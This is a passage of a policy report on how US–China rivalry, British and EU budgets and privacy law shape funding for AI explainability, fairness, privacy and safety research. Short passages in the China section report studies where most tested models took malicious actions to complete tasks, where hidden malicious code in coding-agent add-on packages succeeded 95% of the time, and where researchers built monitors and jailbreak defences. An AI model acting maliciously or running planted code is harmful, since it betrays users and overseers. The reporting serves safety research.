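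The reply makes a convincing case that the results are useful, but it does not answer the objection about who chooses the questions. Military sponsorship also limits who can do the research. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead an AI Forge project, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part.

### Explanations for operators and for people harmed

Suppose an AI system flags a van as carrying weapons. Before acting, an operator needs to know what in the video prompted the warning, how certain the system is, and whether it often misidentifies vans at night. If the military strikes the van and kills a family, the survivors need to know who approved the strike, what information that person had, whether the system had made the same mistake before, and who is accountable.

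A heat map over the van might help the operator, but the survivors would learn almost nothing from it and could not see it without the military's cooperation. Giving the operator an explanation is mostly a problem of engineering and psychology, while giving the survivors one also depends on records, law and access.

The same distinction applies outside war. *Preference for explainable AI* separates explanations that help people combine an AI's advice with their own knowledge from explanations that allow an audit, for instance of whether race influenced a decision. European Union rules give people a "right to explanation" when an algorithm's decision significantly affects them, according to *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), though lawyers dispute how far this right reaches. But decision-makers may prefer not to know what an audit would show,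 and users can now take an accurate prediction without the explanation an audit would need.

Defence money mainly funds explanations for the people who operate AI systems. Gunning and Aha define the intended audience for XAI as the person who relies on the system, and DARPA promises on its *AI Forge* web page that AI will be "understandable to its operators". AI Forge's privacy work also focuses on military users. One challenge is to stop an AI agent from leaking information between levels of secrecy, which protects the military's data more than the public's.

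Military and public needs for explanation overlap to some extent. Turek listed regulators among the people who might need explanations, and AI Forge includes research on keeping verifiable records so that operators can analyse errors and assign accountability. The same records could help a court or a bereaved family, but only if the military released them.

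## What does China fund, and has competition changed it?

China's main civilian science agency also funds research on explainable AI, hoping that systems people can understand will also be more capable. Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI has grown too, from about 15 papers a month in early 2024 to 57 in April 2026. This safety research depends on universities and state laboratories and gets almost no independent money. The clearest effect of rivalry comes from the American chip controls of 2022, after which Chinese researchers published more on doing AI with less computing power.

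### Who sets the priorities

In China, the party and the central government set goals in long-term plans, which ministries and funding agencies turn into programmes. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition, so rivalry was part of the official case for AI research five years before the chip controls. But the State Council also asked for AI that is highly interpretable and copes well with cases unlike those in its training data. It listed privacy-preserving learning among the theories to study, and it wanted the first AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessment methods by 2025.

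In its economy-wide five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, China's government put AI first on its list of frontier technologies and backed specialised chips and open-source software. In its October 2025 proposals for the current plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, the Communist Party's Central Committee asked for breakthroughs in AI theory and core technology, a better supply of computing power, and the use of AI throughout the economy. It also asked for stronger AI laws and ethical rules, but in much less detail.

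The Ministry of Science and Technology pays for large projects with goals that officials define. In 2018, its first call for projects under the 2017 plan offered about 870 million yuan (some $125 million at the time). The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which the ministry oversees, is the main funder of basic research. It mostly lets scientists propose their own topics and asks other scientists to review them.

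In 2023 the Communist Party created a commission above the science ministry to direct science policy. The government explained the reform to China's parliament by citing international competition in science and foreign efforts to contain the country. This is good evidence that rivalry changed who makes decisions, but not that the commission took money from any kind of research.

### NSFC's programme on explainable AI

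NSFC also runs "major research plans", in which a panel of experts steers several years of grants towards one theme. In 2021 it started one called Explainable and Generalisable Next-Generation AI Methods. The agency began from three weaknesses of deep learning: networks fail in unfamiliar conditions, people cannot easily follow how they reach an answer, and they need enormous amounts of data. It invited work on:

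- why deep learning works at all, including how a network with more adjustable numbers than training examples can still handle new cases;
- new methods that people can understand and that carry over from one task to another, for instance by combining data with rules;
- AI for scientific research, such as predicting how molecules behave.

Predicting how molecules behave is closer to capability research than to explainability research, so less of the programme's money goes to explainability than its name implies.

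The grants are modest. Early calls offered about 800,000 yuan for a small three-year project and about 3 million yuan for a larger four-year one. A year's call for 30 small projects and 6 large ones would cost about 42 million yuan ($6.5 million), less than 0.2% of NSFC's yearly budget of more than 30 billion yuan. NSFC also funds some explainability research through ordinary grants, so the programme indicates official interest more than total spending.

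A country that is behind has a particular reason to fund this work. If the leader's advantage is more chips and data, a new method that needs less of both would reduce that advantage. Suppose an American company can use ten times as much computing power as a Chinese rival. A method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing would let the Chinese company match what the American company does today. But NSFC's grantees publish their results, so the American company could adopt the method too and move ahead again.

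The programme fits the earlier prediction about states in a race, because research into why networks generalise helps engineers more than it helps people whose loan applications an algorithm rejected.

The programme may have had causes other than rivalry. NSFC launched it before the chip controls, when DARPA was finishing its own programme and explainable AI was popular in universities everywhere. Official support has continued. In 2024, a national standards committee called for more research on explainability in a safety framework, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, and foreign minister Wang Yi named better interpretability as part of AI safety.

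### Chinese papers on frontier safety

The best record of Chinese safety research comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation that keeps a public database of papers. Its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, gives the early figures. The later ones come from Concordia's July 2026 report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

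| Period | Papers a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 | Average |
| The six months before May 2024 | Nearly 15 | Average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | One month |
| April 2026 | 57 | One month |

Output almost quadrupled in two years. Monthly output can spike, for example before a conference deadline, but other evidence suggests that April 2026 was fairly typical. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), notes for a podcast about a two-week visit, put the total at 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026.

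The figures depend on what Concordia includes. For its 2024 report, it counted preprints and published papers on "frontier" AI to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. "Frontier" mostly meant large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. Concordia left out work on smaller models, on autonomous weapons, and on protecting data and model files from theft. It had to separate safety from security itself, because the Chinese term for AI safety covers both.

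These rules make the count a poor measure of accountability and data-protection research. A study showing that a hospital's small diagnostic model makes more mistakes with older patients would not be counted, and neither would most research on federated learning. The rules may also exaggerate growth, because a researcher who studied the inner workings of a small language model in 2022 and now studies those of a large one would be newly counted without having changed subject.

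A rising count does not necessarily mean a rising share, because Chinese AI research as a whole has also grown fast. Comparing the two growth rates requires broader publication data.

In 2024 Concordia found that the most popular topic was alignment, which it defined as controlling what AI systems tend to do and making that benefit society. Robustness research was also strong, but interpretability research was weak, partly because much of it used models too small to qualify. Concordia named 11 key research groups that year, mostly at universities. By 2026 it named 28, 20 of them at universities.

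Since then researchers have moved towards AI agents, and Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a flood of papers on them:

- Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten advanced models in situations where only a malicious act would complete the task. Eight of the models misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and better reasoning did not reduce the problem.
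- Shanghai AI Lab built a monitor that flags unsafe behaviour by an agent and also traces where the risk came from and how the agent failed. It released the monitor for anyone to use.
- A third team hid malicious code inside add-on packages for coding agents. Its attack worked 95% of the time, compared with 11% for a crude one.

Interpretability research has grown as well. In March 2026, Shanghai AI Lab published a study of the gap between a model's compliant answers and its internal representations of moral questions. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, published a defence against prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Research on making AI resist attack is compatible with military interests in China, as it is in the United States.

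A domestic scare probably did more than rivalry to turn Chinese research toward agents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes how OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry, the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security issued warnings, and several research groups then published security tools for it. Some agent research was already under way, but the warnings created official interest in it.

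### Who pays for safety work

Government-backed institutions do much of China's safety research, but safety is not the main job of any of the largest. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains its own models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, tests AI products among many other duties. Shanghai AI Lab comes closest to specialising in safety. It has a dedicated safety programme and co-wrote about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's 2026 count, but it also builds a family of language models.

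Shanghai AI Lab's director, Zhou Bowen, argues that capability and safety should rise together along a "45-degree line". That idea suits a state that wants both, but according to the podcast, Chinese models are visibly below the line. In March 2026, Zhou became chair of a new AI safety working group at TC260, China's main standards committee for the subject.

Official priorities can narrow what such institutions study. CAICT launched a broad safety benchmark in 2024, but the results it published in 2025 covered only false statements and the security of AI-written code. In February 2026 it widened the benchmark to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but its testing plans for the first half of the year still covered only part of that list.

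In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety work in China has "basically no money". By contrast, he estimated Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year and expected it to pass $1 billion the following year.

China has 539 billionaires by *Forbes*' count, so a lack of rich people doesn't explain the shortage of AI safety philanthropy. Chinese donors gave about 14.6 billion yuan ($2 billion) to scientific research in 2023, according to charity figures reported by EconoTimes. That is more than three times Corvino's highest estimate of Western safety philanthropy, although the figures don't show how much, if any, went to AI safety. Companies provide more than three quarters of Chinese donations, and most of the money goes to established causes such as health and education.

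The law discourages donors from setting up anything like the foundations that built the Western field:

- Under the 2016 Charity Law, charities must register and accept government supervision. A 2023 amendment added that charitable work upholds the party's leadership.
- Under the Overseas NGO Law, foreign non-profits need a registered office or an approved Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must go through the partner's bank account. The police oversee the system.

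China's 2016 rules on foreign money had a large effect on non-profits. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British institute ODI whom Corvino cites, found that many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80% to 90% of their money from abroad to getting the same proportion at home. The rules came before the AI rivalry became intense, and the government's wider aim was to limit foreign influence on groups such as human rights organisations. Distrust between states therefore made independent safety research harder to fund in China, though the rules were not a response to AI.

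Corvino's estimate exaggerates the gap if it is read as a comparison of all safety funding. It leaves out government spending in both places, and Chinese state laboratories do not publish what they spend on safety. The estimate is better evidence of who chooses the research questions. An American foundation can fund a topic that the government considers strange or unwelcome, whereas a researcher at a Chinese state laboratory has to work within an institution that has other goals. This difference probably matters least for robustness, which officials want, and most for research on how the state itself uses AI.

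Companies may also provide funding. In October 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, formed a safety and alignment team at its AI laboratory and set out to hire ten researchers, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. It promised the team computing resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. If it keeps the promise, the team could study models that university groups cannot afford to run.

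### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, and has no budget or staff of its own. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

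They found that its main function is to represent China in international discussions. It shows few signs of testing models itself, as the British and American institutes do, though some of its members run their own tests. Members check for outputs that the government thinks damage China's image, and for dangers that also worry researchers elsewhere, such as advice on making harmful chemicals. American officials also worry about political content, and CAISI has checked Chinese models for Communist Party narratives.

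Competition seems to have both helped create CnAISDA and limited what it does. Singer and colleagues attribute the government's support mainly to its wish to join global discussions, and trace the network to scientists who had worried about catastrophic risks for years. Once Britain and the United States had safety institutes, China needed a counterpart to meet them. But the government's immediate priority was economic growth through AI, and a network that only talks to foreigners places no burden on Chinese developers.

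The network has had some domestic influence. It hosted the first main session on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2025, where Chinese companies renewed voluntary safety commitments under its name. DeepSeek had signed the original version in December 2024 but was missing from the new one, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

### Rules that create work for researchers

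Much of the Chinese demand for accountability research comes from regulation. The government has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2022 and limits price discrimination by online platforms. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued rules requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review the ethics of AI projects before they start. CAICT and another state institute plan to write supporting standards for assessing ethical risks.

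Such rules give researchers a reason to study how to audit a delivery company's algorithm or a price-setting system, but they give much less support to anyone who wants to audit the police. An American organisation such as ProPublica could audit a court's risk scores and publish the result, whereas a Chinese charity trying the same would need court data from the government that supervises it.

Independent accountability research is weak in China, probably more because of the political system than because of competition, though rivalry can add to the problem. Singer and colleagues describe the government as avoiding binding safety duties that could hold back its developers, which would reduce demand for audits.

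### Data protection and data sharing

China strengthened its privacy law while competing hard in AI. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, companies need consent or another legal basis to handle personal data and may collect no more than they need. For serious violations, regulators can fine them up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue. When an automated decision greatly affects people, they can demand an explanation and refuse to have it made by an algorithm alone.

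This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a state in a race will refuse to restrict data. But the law is much stricter with companies than with government agencies, which need not tell people they are collecting their data if doing so would obstruct official duties. Part of the motive was to keep Chinese data from foreigners. In 2022 the internet regulator fined Didi, a ride-hailing company that had listed its shares in New York, about 8 billion yuan for violating data laws.

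The government has also promoted computing on data that stays with its owner. In a December 2022 policy document, the party and the State Council asked for public data to be "usable but not visible". The National Data Administration, set up in 2023, then announced a plan for more than 100 "trusted data spaces" by 2028, in which organisations can share data under agreed controls.

One of the techniques, secure multiparty computation, works roughly as follows. Suppose three banks want to know a customer's total debt, and the customer owes them 40, 25 and 10. Each bank splits its figure into three random-looking pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

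| | Piece for bank A | Piece for bank B | Piece for bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A's figure, 40 | 12 | 9 | 19 |
| Bank B's figure, 25 | 30 | −8 | 3 |
| Bank C's figure, 10 | −5 | 20 | −5 |
| Sum that each bank announces | 37 | 21 | 17 |

The three announced sums add up to 75, the customer's total debt, and no bank has told another what the customer owes it. But the customer may be worse off, because all three lenders now know a total that none of them knew before. The technique protects the banks' records from one another and lets the banks use them more, without reducing how much data anyone collects. A government that wants more data for AI would support such a technique.

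The state's demand for surveillance data has also influenced what companies build. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman linked nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to companies that make facial-recognition software and to reports of local unrest. After unrest, local authorities bought more facial recognition for their police. Companies that won such contracts released about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for commercial customers.

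In a related paper, *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman offered an explanation. Police contracts gave companies access to large amounts of surveillance data, which they could use to train their software. Companies whose contracts came with more data later developed more commercial products.

These results show how strongly a government buyer can steer AI work, but they are based on counts of software products, not research papers. The data also end before the privacy law, so they can't show whether the law weakened the effect. Most importantly, the driving force was the government's wish to control its own population. Domestic politics explains the growth in Chinese surveillance technology better than competition with the United States does, though the growth alone could easily be mistaken for a result of that competition.

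### What the chip controls did to Chinese research

American controls on AI chips are a better test because they are an act of rivalry with a known date. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines how Chinese researchers and programmers responded to them.

One study searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for work on doing more with limited computing power, such as shrinking trained models, adapting them by training only a few of their parameters, and running them on phones. Chinese output on these subjects grew relative to American output after the US export controls of October 2022.

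The measure compares numbers of papers without adjusting for total output, so the gap between the countries can grow even if neither changes its priorities. Suppose researchers in each country published 1,000 papers in 2022, 100 of them on efficiency. If Chinese output then tripled and American output doubled, with efficiency still at 10% in both, China would have 300 such papers and the United States 200. Jin and colleagues also count each author separately, so a paper by ten people adds ten to the total.

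One study of programmers counted how often people on GitHub, a site for sharing software, made their own copies of projects related to language models around four American policy events between August 2022 and December 2024, including three rounds of chip controls. Copying rose by about 14 copies a week for every 100 projects among users the study classed as Chinese, and by about one among users it classed as American.

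They inferred people's locations from the hour of each copy, assigning hours up to 17 to China. If those hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, as GitHub's records are, then people in Europe during office hours and in New York at nine in the morning are also counted as being in China. DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after the last event, so some of the copying may reflect enthusiasm for a strong new model.

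Other evidence makes the effect more believable. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 using H800s, chips that Nvidia had made for China to comply with earlier controls. *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (Colville, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, suggested at a summit in January 2026 that the chip limits might force discoveries in efficiency. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, was less optimistic, putting China's chance of overtaking the United States within three to five years at 20% and citing the chip shortage as one reason.

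The controls also create more work. Engineers have to adapt models to Chinese chips, which adds to the shortage of computing power, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Chinese companies still train most of their leading models on Nvidia-class hardware that they reach through partners abroad, so the controls have limited their access without cutting it off completely.

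Efficiency research is also capability research, so the controls seem to have shifted Chinese work from one kind of capability research to another. They did not visibly shrink safety research, since Concordia's counts of it rose over the same years. But they could have made some safety studies harder, because testing the largest models takes many of the same scarce chips.

The case that chip controls pushed China towards open models is weaker. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The government had encouraged open-source software in its 2021 five-year plan, and the slogan Xi Jinping used in July 2026, "open source and openness", goes back to the 2017 AI plan, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*. Companies also release open models to win users. The controls probably strengthened an existing policy, because a Chinese developer can keep using a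 downloaded model whatever the US government decides.

China's open models have helped explainability research outside the country. Studying a model's inner workings requires its weights, which the leading American companies usually keep private. In January 2026 researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind published a study using Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 to test ways of detecting when a model withholds what it knows. They asked the models about subjects that Chinese developers train them to avoid. Roughly 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

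Beijing may now limit this openness. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 kinds of AI technology, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Companies would need a licence to send the most advanced models abroad, including any with at least two trillion parameters, though the draft provides for automatic licences. The draft would also restrict exports of highly capable tools for detecting AI-generated content and ban some cross-border deepfake detection. Those tools help protect the public, so the rules could make it harder for Chinese researchers to share safety work as well as capability work.

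## Have Britain and the European Union changed course?

Since 2025 Britain has put more money into keeping advanced AI under control, but it has told its main AI testing body not to work on bias. The European Union (EU) still funds research on trustworthy AI, though it puts far more money into computing power. In November 2025 its executive, the European Commission, also proposed loosening EU privacy rules so that companies could train AI more easily.

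Neither Britain nor the EU is close to winning the race for the most capable AI, since most of the world's computing power for AI is in the United States and China. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team far enough behind has no reason to cut precautions. But they can still compete for investment, customers and independence from foreign suppliers. Bego argues that fear of relying on others for AI is leading more countries to look for alternatives, even if they perform less well.

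### A British institute with a narrower remit

Early in 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute. The institute tests the most powerful models before their release and studies the risks they pose. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich.

According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

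Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, he told Parliament that deciding what counts as bias had never been central to that work (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). He wrote that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that in 2023 the government had pledged that the institute would study bias and misinformation.

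Both accounts could be true if bias was part of the remit but got little attention. Either way, the scheme that Kyle named was a weak replacement, because it offered only up to £400,000 in total when it opened in 2023.

Critics objected to different parts of the change. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies how AI affects society, was among those alarmed that the agency had dropped its focus on bias. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more worried about the military partnership. It warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that advanced models have security weaknesses that could endanger a country that uses them for defence.

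### What the institute has funded since

| Date | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 a project | Challenge Fund, for research on safeguards, misuse and failures in critical systems |
| July 2025 | £15m | Alignment Project at its launch |
| October 2025 | £60m a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 | The institute's planned budget |
| February 2026 | £27m | Alignment Project after new partners joined |
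| October 2026 | An additional £120m | The institute's testing and research |

The Alignment Project, which funds research on alignment and on keeping AI systems under human control, is the clearest case of growth. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, which works out at about £450,000 each. The government published a combined total for alignment and control.

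Only part of that total is British public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, and the Canadian and Australian governments. Some of these companies are therefore helping to pay for research organised by the institute that tests their models.

The growth may not continue. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of grants that summer. The AI Security Institute later wrote on the web page for *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

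The institute's budget was at first due to shrink slightly. The science and technology department planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). With inflation at 2%, £60 million in the last of those four years would buy only what £56.5 million buys in the first. The department's whole research budget was meant to grow faster than inflation, so the institute's share of it would have fallen.

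The extra £120 million changed that. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify over how many years the government will spend the money. If the government spreads it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year, two thirds more than planned.

Rivalry with China was probably not the immediate reason for the increase. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links it to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The funding was probably already being prepared by then, but fear of cyberattacks had been growing for months. The technology industry's trade body, techUK,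 had also asked for the increase before the Budget (*Budget Bytes*, 2026).

By techUK's count, the Budget provided more than £415 million for AI security. This included £120 million for the institute, £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber-defence schemes. The Treasury's list has no item aimed at discrimination by AI or the protection of personal data.

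The institute's total budget therefore grew while its scope narrowed. The narrowing is harder to measure in pounds, because DSIT gives the institute a single budget line, which doesn't show whether it ever spent much on bias.

### Universities and the Alan Turing Institute

Britain still includes explainability and fairness in its plans for university research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, is directing more than £1.6 billion at AI. In its strategy, UKRI wants Britain to lead in explainable AI by 2031 and promises to support research on safety and reducing bias. It also expects this research to produce economic growth and "national advantage".

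The first call in UKRI's main AI programme was about explainability. *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* offered up to £10 million over two years for risky, fundamental work, with applications closing in October 2026. Each project could receive at most £482,000, so the full amount would fund at least 20. Applicants could study a model's inner workings, build systems that are easier to understand from the start, or tailor explanations to people with different levels of expertise.

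That last option is broader than what DARPA usually funds, since it could include explanations for patients or loan applicants. But UKRI refused to fund projects that were mostly legal, ethical or social science. A team could use the grant to work out how to explain a refused loan, but not for a study mainly about whether the applicant can use the explanation to overturn the decision.

The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, has moved much further towards defence. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to its chair, asking the institute to redirect its non-defence work towards defence, national security and Britain's own AI capabilities. According to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*, the institute then closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit its new direction.

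BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reports a staff complaint to the charity regulator that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding if it did not put defence first. If so, the minister was using money directly to change what researchers studied. The figure of 78 projects overstates the damage, however, because some of them had finished, and it doesn't show how many dealt with fairness, privacy or explanation.

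Dissatisfaction with the institute's performance was another motive. In 2026 an independent panel found that the institute's value for money was not yet satisfactory, according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The panel recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". By November, a further review found that the institute was on the right path after a turbulent period, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

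### Trustworthy AI in the EU's research budget

The EU's commitment to trustworthy AI dates from 2019, when an expert group appointed by the Commission listed seven requirements, among them human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. The Commission built the idea into Horizon Europe, its €95.5 billion research programme for 2021 to 2027. One group of funding calls covers the "human-centred and ethical development" of technology and included an early call for ways to tackle gender, race and other biases in AI.

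Later calls in the same group also funded capability research. In May 2024 the Commission offered €65 million for AI, with €50 million for giving large AI models new abilities and new kinds of data and €15 million for explainable and robust systems. Counting funding by the calls' heading would class all €65 million as support for human-centred AI.

The Commission opened those calls before DeepSeek released R1 and before Trump's second term began, so neither can explain the balance. In January 2026 it offered more than €300 million for AI and related technologies, and still described part of this as support for trustworthy AI.

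The newer money is for computing and adoption. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training advanced models. In October 2025 the Commission added about €1 billion to help industry and public services use AI.

Comparing the €20 billion with the €15 million would be misleading, because the €20 billion includes private investment and pays for buildings and chips, while the €15 million is a single set of research grants. Computing power can also help explainability researchers, who otherwise struggle to study large models. Still, the announcements show where the Commission expects Europe to compete.

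In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for the next research programme, which would run from 2028 to 2034 and work closely with a new European Competitiveness Fund. The budget would grow enough that, before inflation, the share going to explainability, accountability and data protection could fall by 45% without reducing the amount they receive.

The proposal would also open the programme to dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications. Horizon Europe was designed for civilian research, with a separate European Defence Fund for military work. The change would favour research on robustness over research on limiting what a state collects about its citizens. The member states must agree unanimously on the EU's overall budget, so the Commission may not get the sum it asked for.

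### Looser privacy rules for AI training

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. To use personal data, an organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the harm to people's rights. Stricter rules protect sensitive data, such as health records.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed several changes in a package, the Digital Omnibus. The main argument for them was competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank who had reported on the EU's economy for the Commission, argued that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20% compared with American ones. The Commission estimated that its wider package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Neither figure includes what people would lose if companies protected their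 data less well.

In a joint opinion in February 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, and the EU's data-protection supervisor supported simpler rules but urged lawmakers to reject a narrower definition of personal data. Under the Commission's proposal, the same record could be personal data for a hospital that knows the patient's name but not for a company that receives the record without the name and has no reasonable way to learn it. The regulators feared that this change would remove a great deal of information from the law's protection.

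The proposed clause on legitimate interest might change less, because the Board accepted in December 2024 that companies could sometimes rely on this basis to develop AI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, relied on it in May 2025 when it started training AI on European adults' public posts, after letting them object.

The Commission cannot make these changes alone. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text, and either can insist on removing a clause. The proposal is therefore good evidence of the Commission's priorities but weaker evidence of what companies will be allowed to do.

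Like rules on audits, privacy law creates demand for research because companies pay for methods that help them comply. Suppose a company with a turnover of €5 billion estimates a 10% chance of receiving the maximum fine of €200 million (4% of turnover). Its expected loss would be €20 million, so a €10 million research project that removed the risk would be worth paying for. If looser rules cut the chance to 2%, the expected loss would fall to €4 million and the project would cost more than it saved.

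The effect would differ between kinds of privacy research, since each change weakens one need and can strengthen another:

| Proposed change | Work that could lose demand | Work that could gain demand |
|---|---|---|
| Data is not personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the people in it | Stronger protection for data without names | Tests of whether someone could still identify them |
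| Companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, if people can object | Better ways of asking for consent | Removing one person's data from a trained model |
| Some sensitive data may stay in training sets if removing it takes disproportionate effort | Thorough cleaning of data | Keeping sensitive details out of a model's answers |

On balance, the changes would probably move research away from limiting what companies use and towards managing the consequences. This prediction is based on incentives, and universities with public grants could still continue the older work.

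Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, loosened its version first. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies use software to make important decisions about people in more situations, with tighter limits where sensitive data is involved. Companies must tell people about these decisions and let them challenge the result and ask for human review. These duties may create some demand for explanations that ordinary people can use, even though the law gives people less power to avoid automated decisions.

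### From safety to prosperity at the G7

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies that includes Britain, France, Germany and Italy, has changed how it talks about AI more sharply than its members have changed their budgets. Kraus traced the group's references to AI from a 1982 speech by French president François Mitterrand to the 2025 summit. In 2018 the leaders promised to encourage industry to deal with accountability and bias, and in 2019 they mentioned privacy. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the G7 produced a code of conduct that covered safety research and tests for dangerous abilities.

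The leaders' 2025 statement, on AI for prosperity, does not contain the word "safety". The main risks it raises are strain on power grids and some people or countries missing out on the technology. The names of the global AI summits changed too, from the AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026.

Kraus quoted from the documents but did not describe a formal method for coding them. A stronger study would apply the same list of terms to every statement and adjust for length, since drafters could leave a word out of one document by accident. He does give counterexamples, such as joint testing by several countries' AI institutes.

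Wording is a poor guide to spending, since Britain took "safety" out of the name of its AI institute and then put more money into alignment research.

Kraus attributes the turn to several causes, including the Trump administration, competition with China and lobbying by companies. His best evidence that Trump was not the only cause is France. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. By late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election, it was resisting such rules alongside Germany and Italy, and the three governments wrote of Europe's place in the "global race of AI". By then France also had a company to protect, the start-up Mistral, which had raised €105 million that June. One of Mistral's co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the costs of complying with the act could kill the company.

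## Do published papers and company research show a shift?

As the rivalry has intensified, published safety research has grown faster than AI research as a whole, and leading AI conferences accepted more papers on fairness, explainability and privacy in 2025 than in any earlier year. There is better evidence of a shift at companies, which build most of the leading models but publish very little about bias. Many of them also scored lower on openness in 2025 than in 2024.

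### How ETO's classifier picks out safety papers

Nobody could read every AI paper to see whether it concerns safety, so ETO, the research observatory at Georgetown University, sorts its database with software. ETO's *Documentation* puts the database at more than 280 million scholarly articles. ETO built the classifier in four steps:

1. Staff marked a set of papers as safety research or not, following a written definition.
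2. They wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept a rule only if at least 74% of the papers it picked out really were about safety.
3. They applied the rules to a larger set of papers, which gave those papers rough labels.
4. They trained a model on the rough labels, tested it on papers they had set aside, and ran it on the English-language AI papers in the database.

The result is an estimate, and ETO warns that the model sometimes includes papers that are not about safety and misses some that are. According to its description of its data, ETO's parent body, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), runs the safety classifier only on papers that other software has already labelled as AI, computer vision, robotics or language processing. So the classifier might never process a legal article on who should pay when a diagnostic tool fails.

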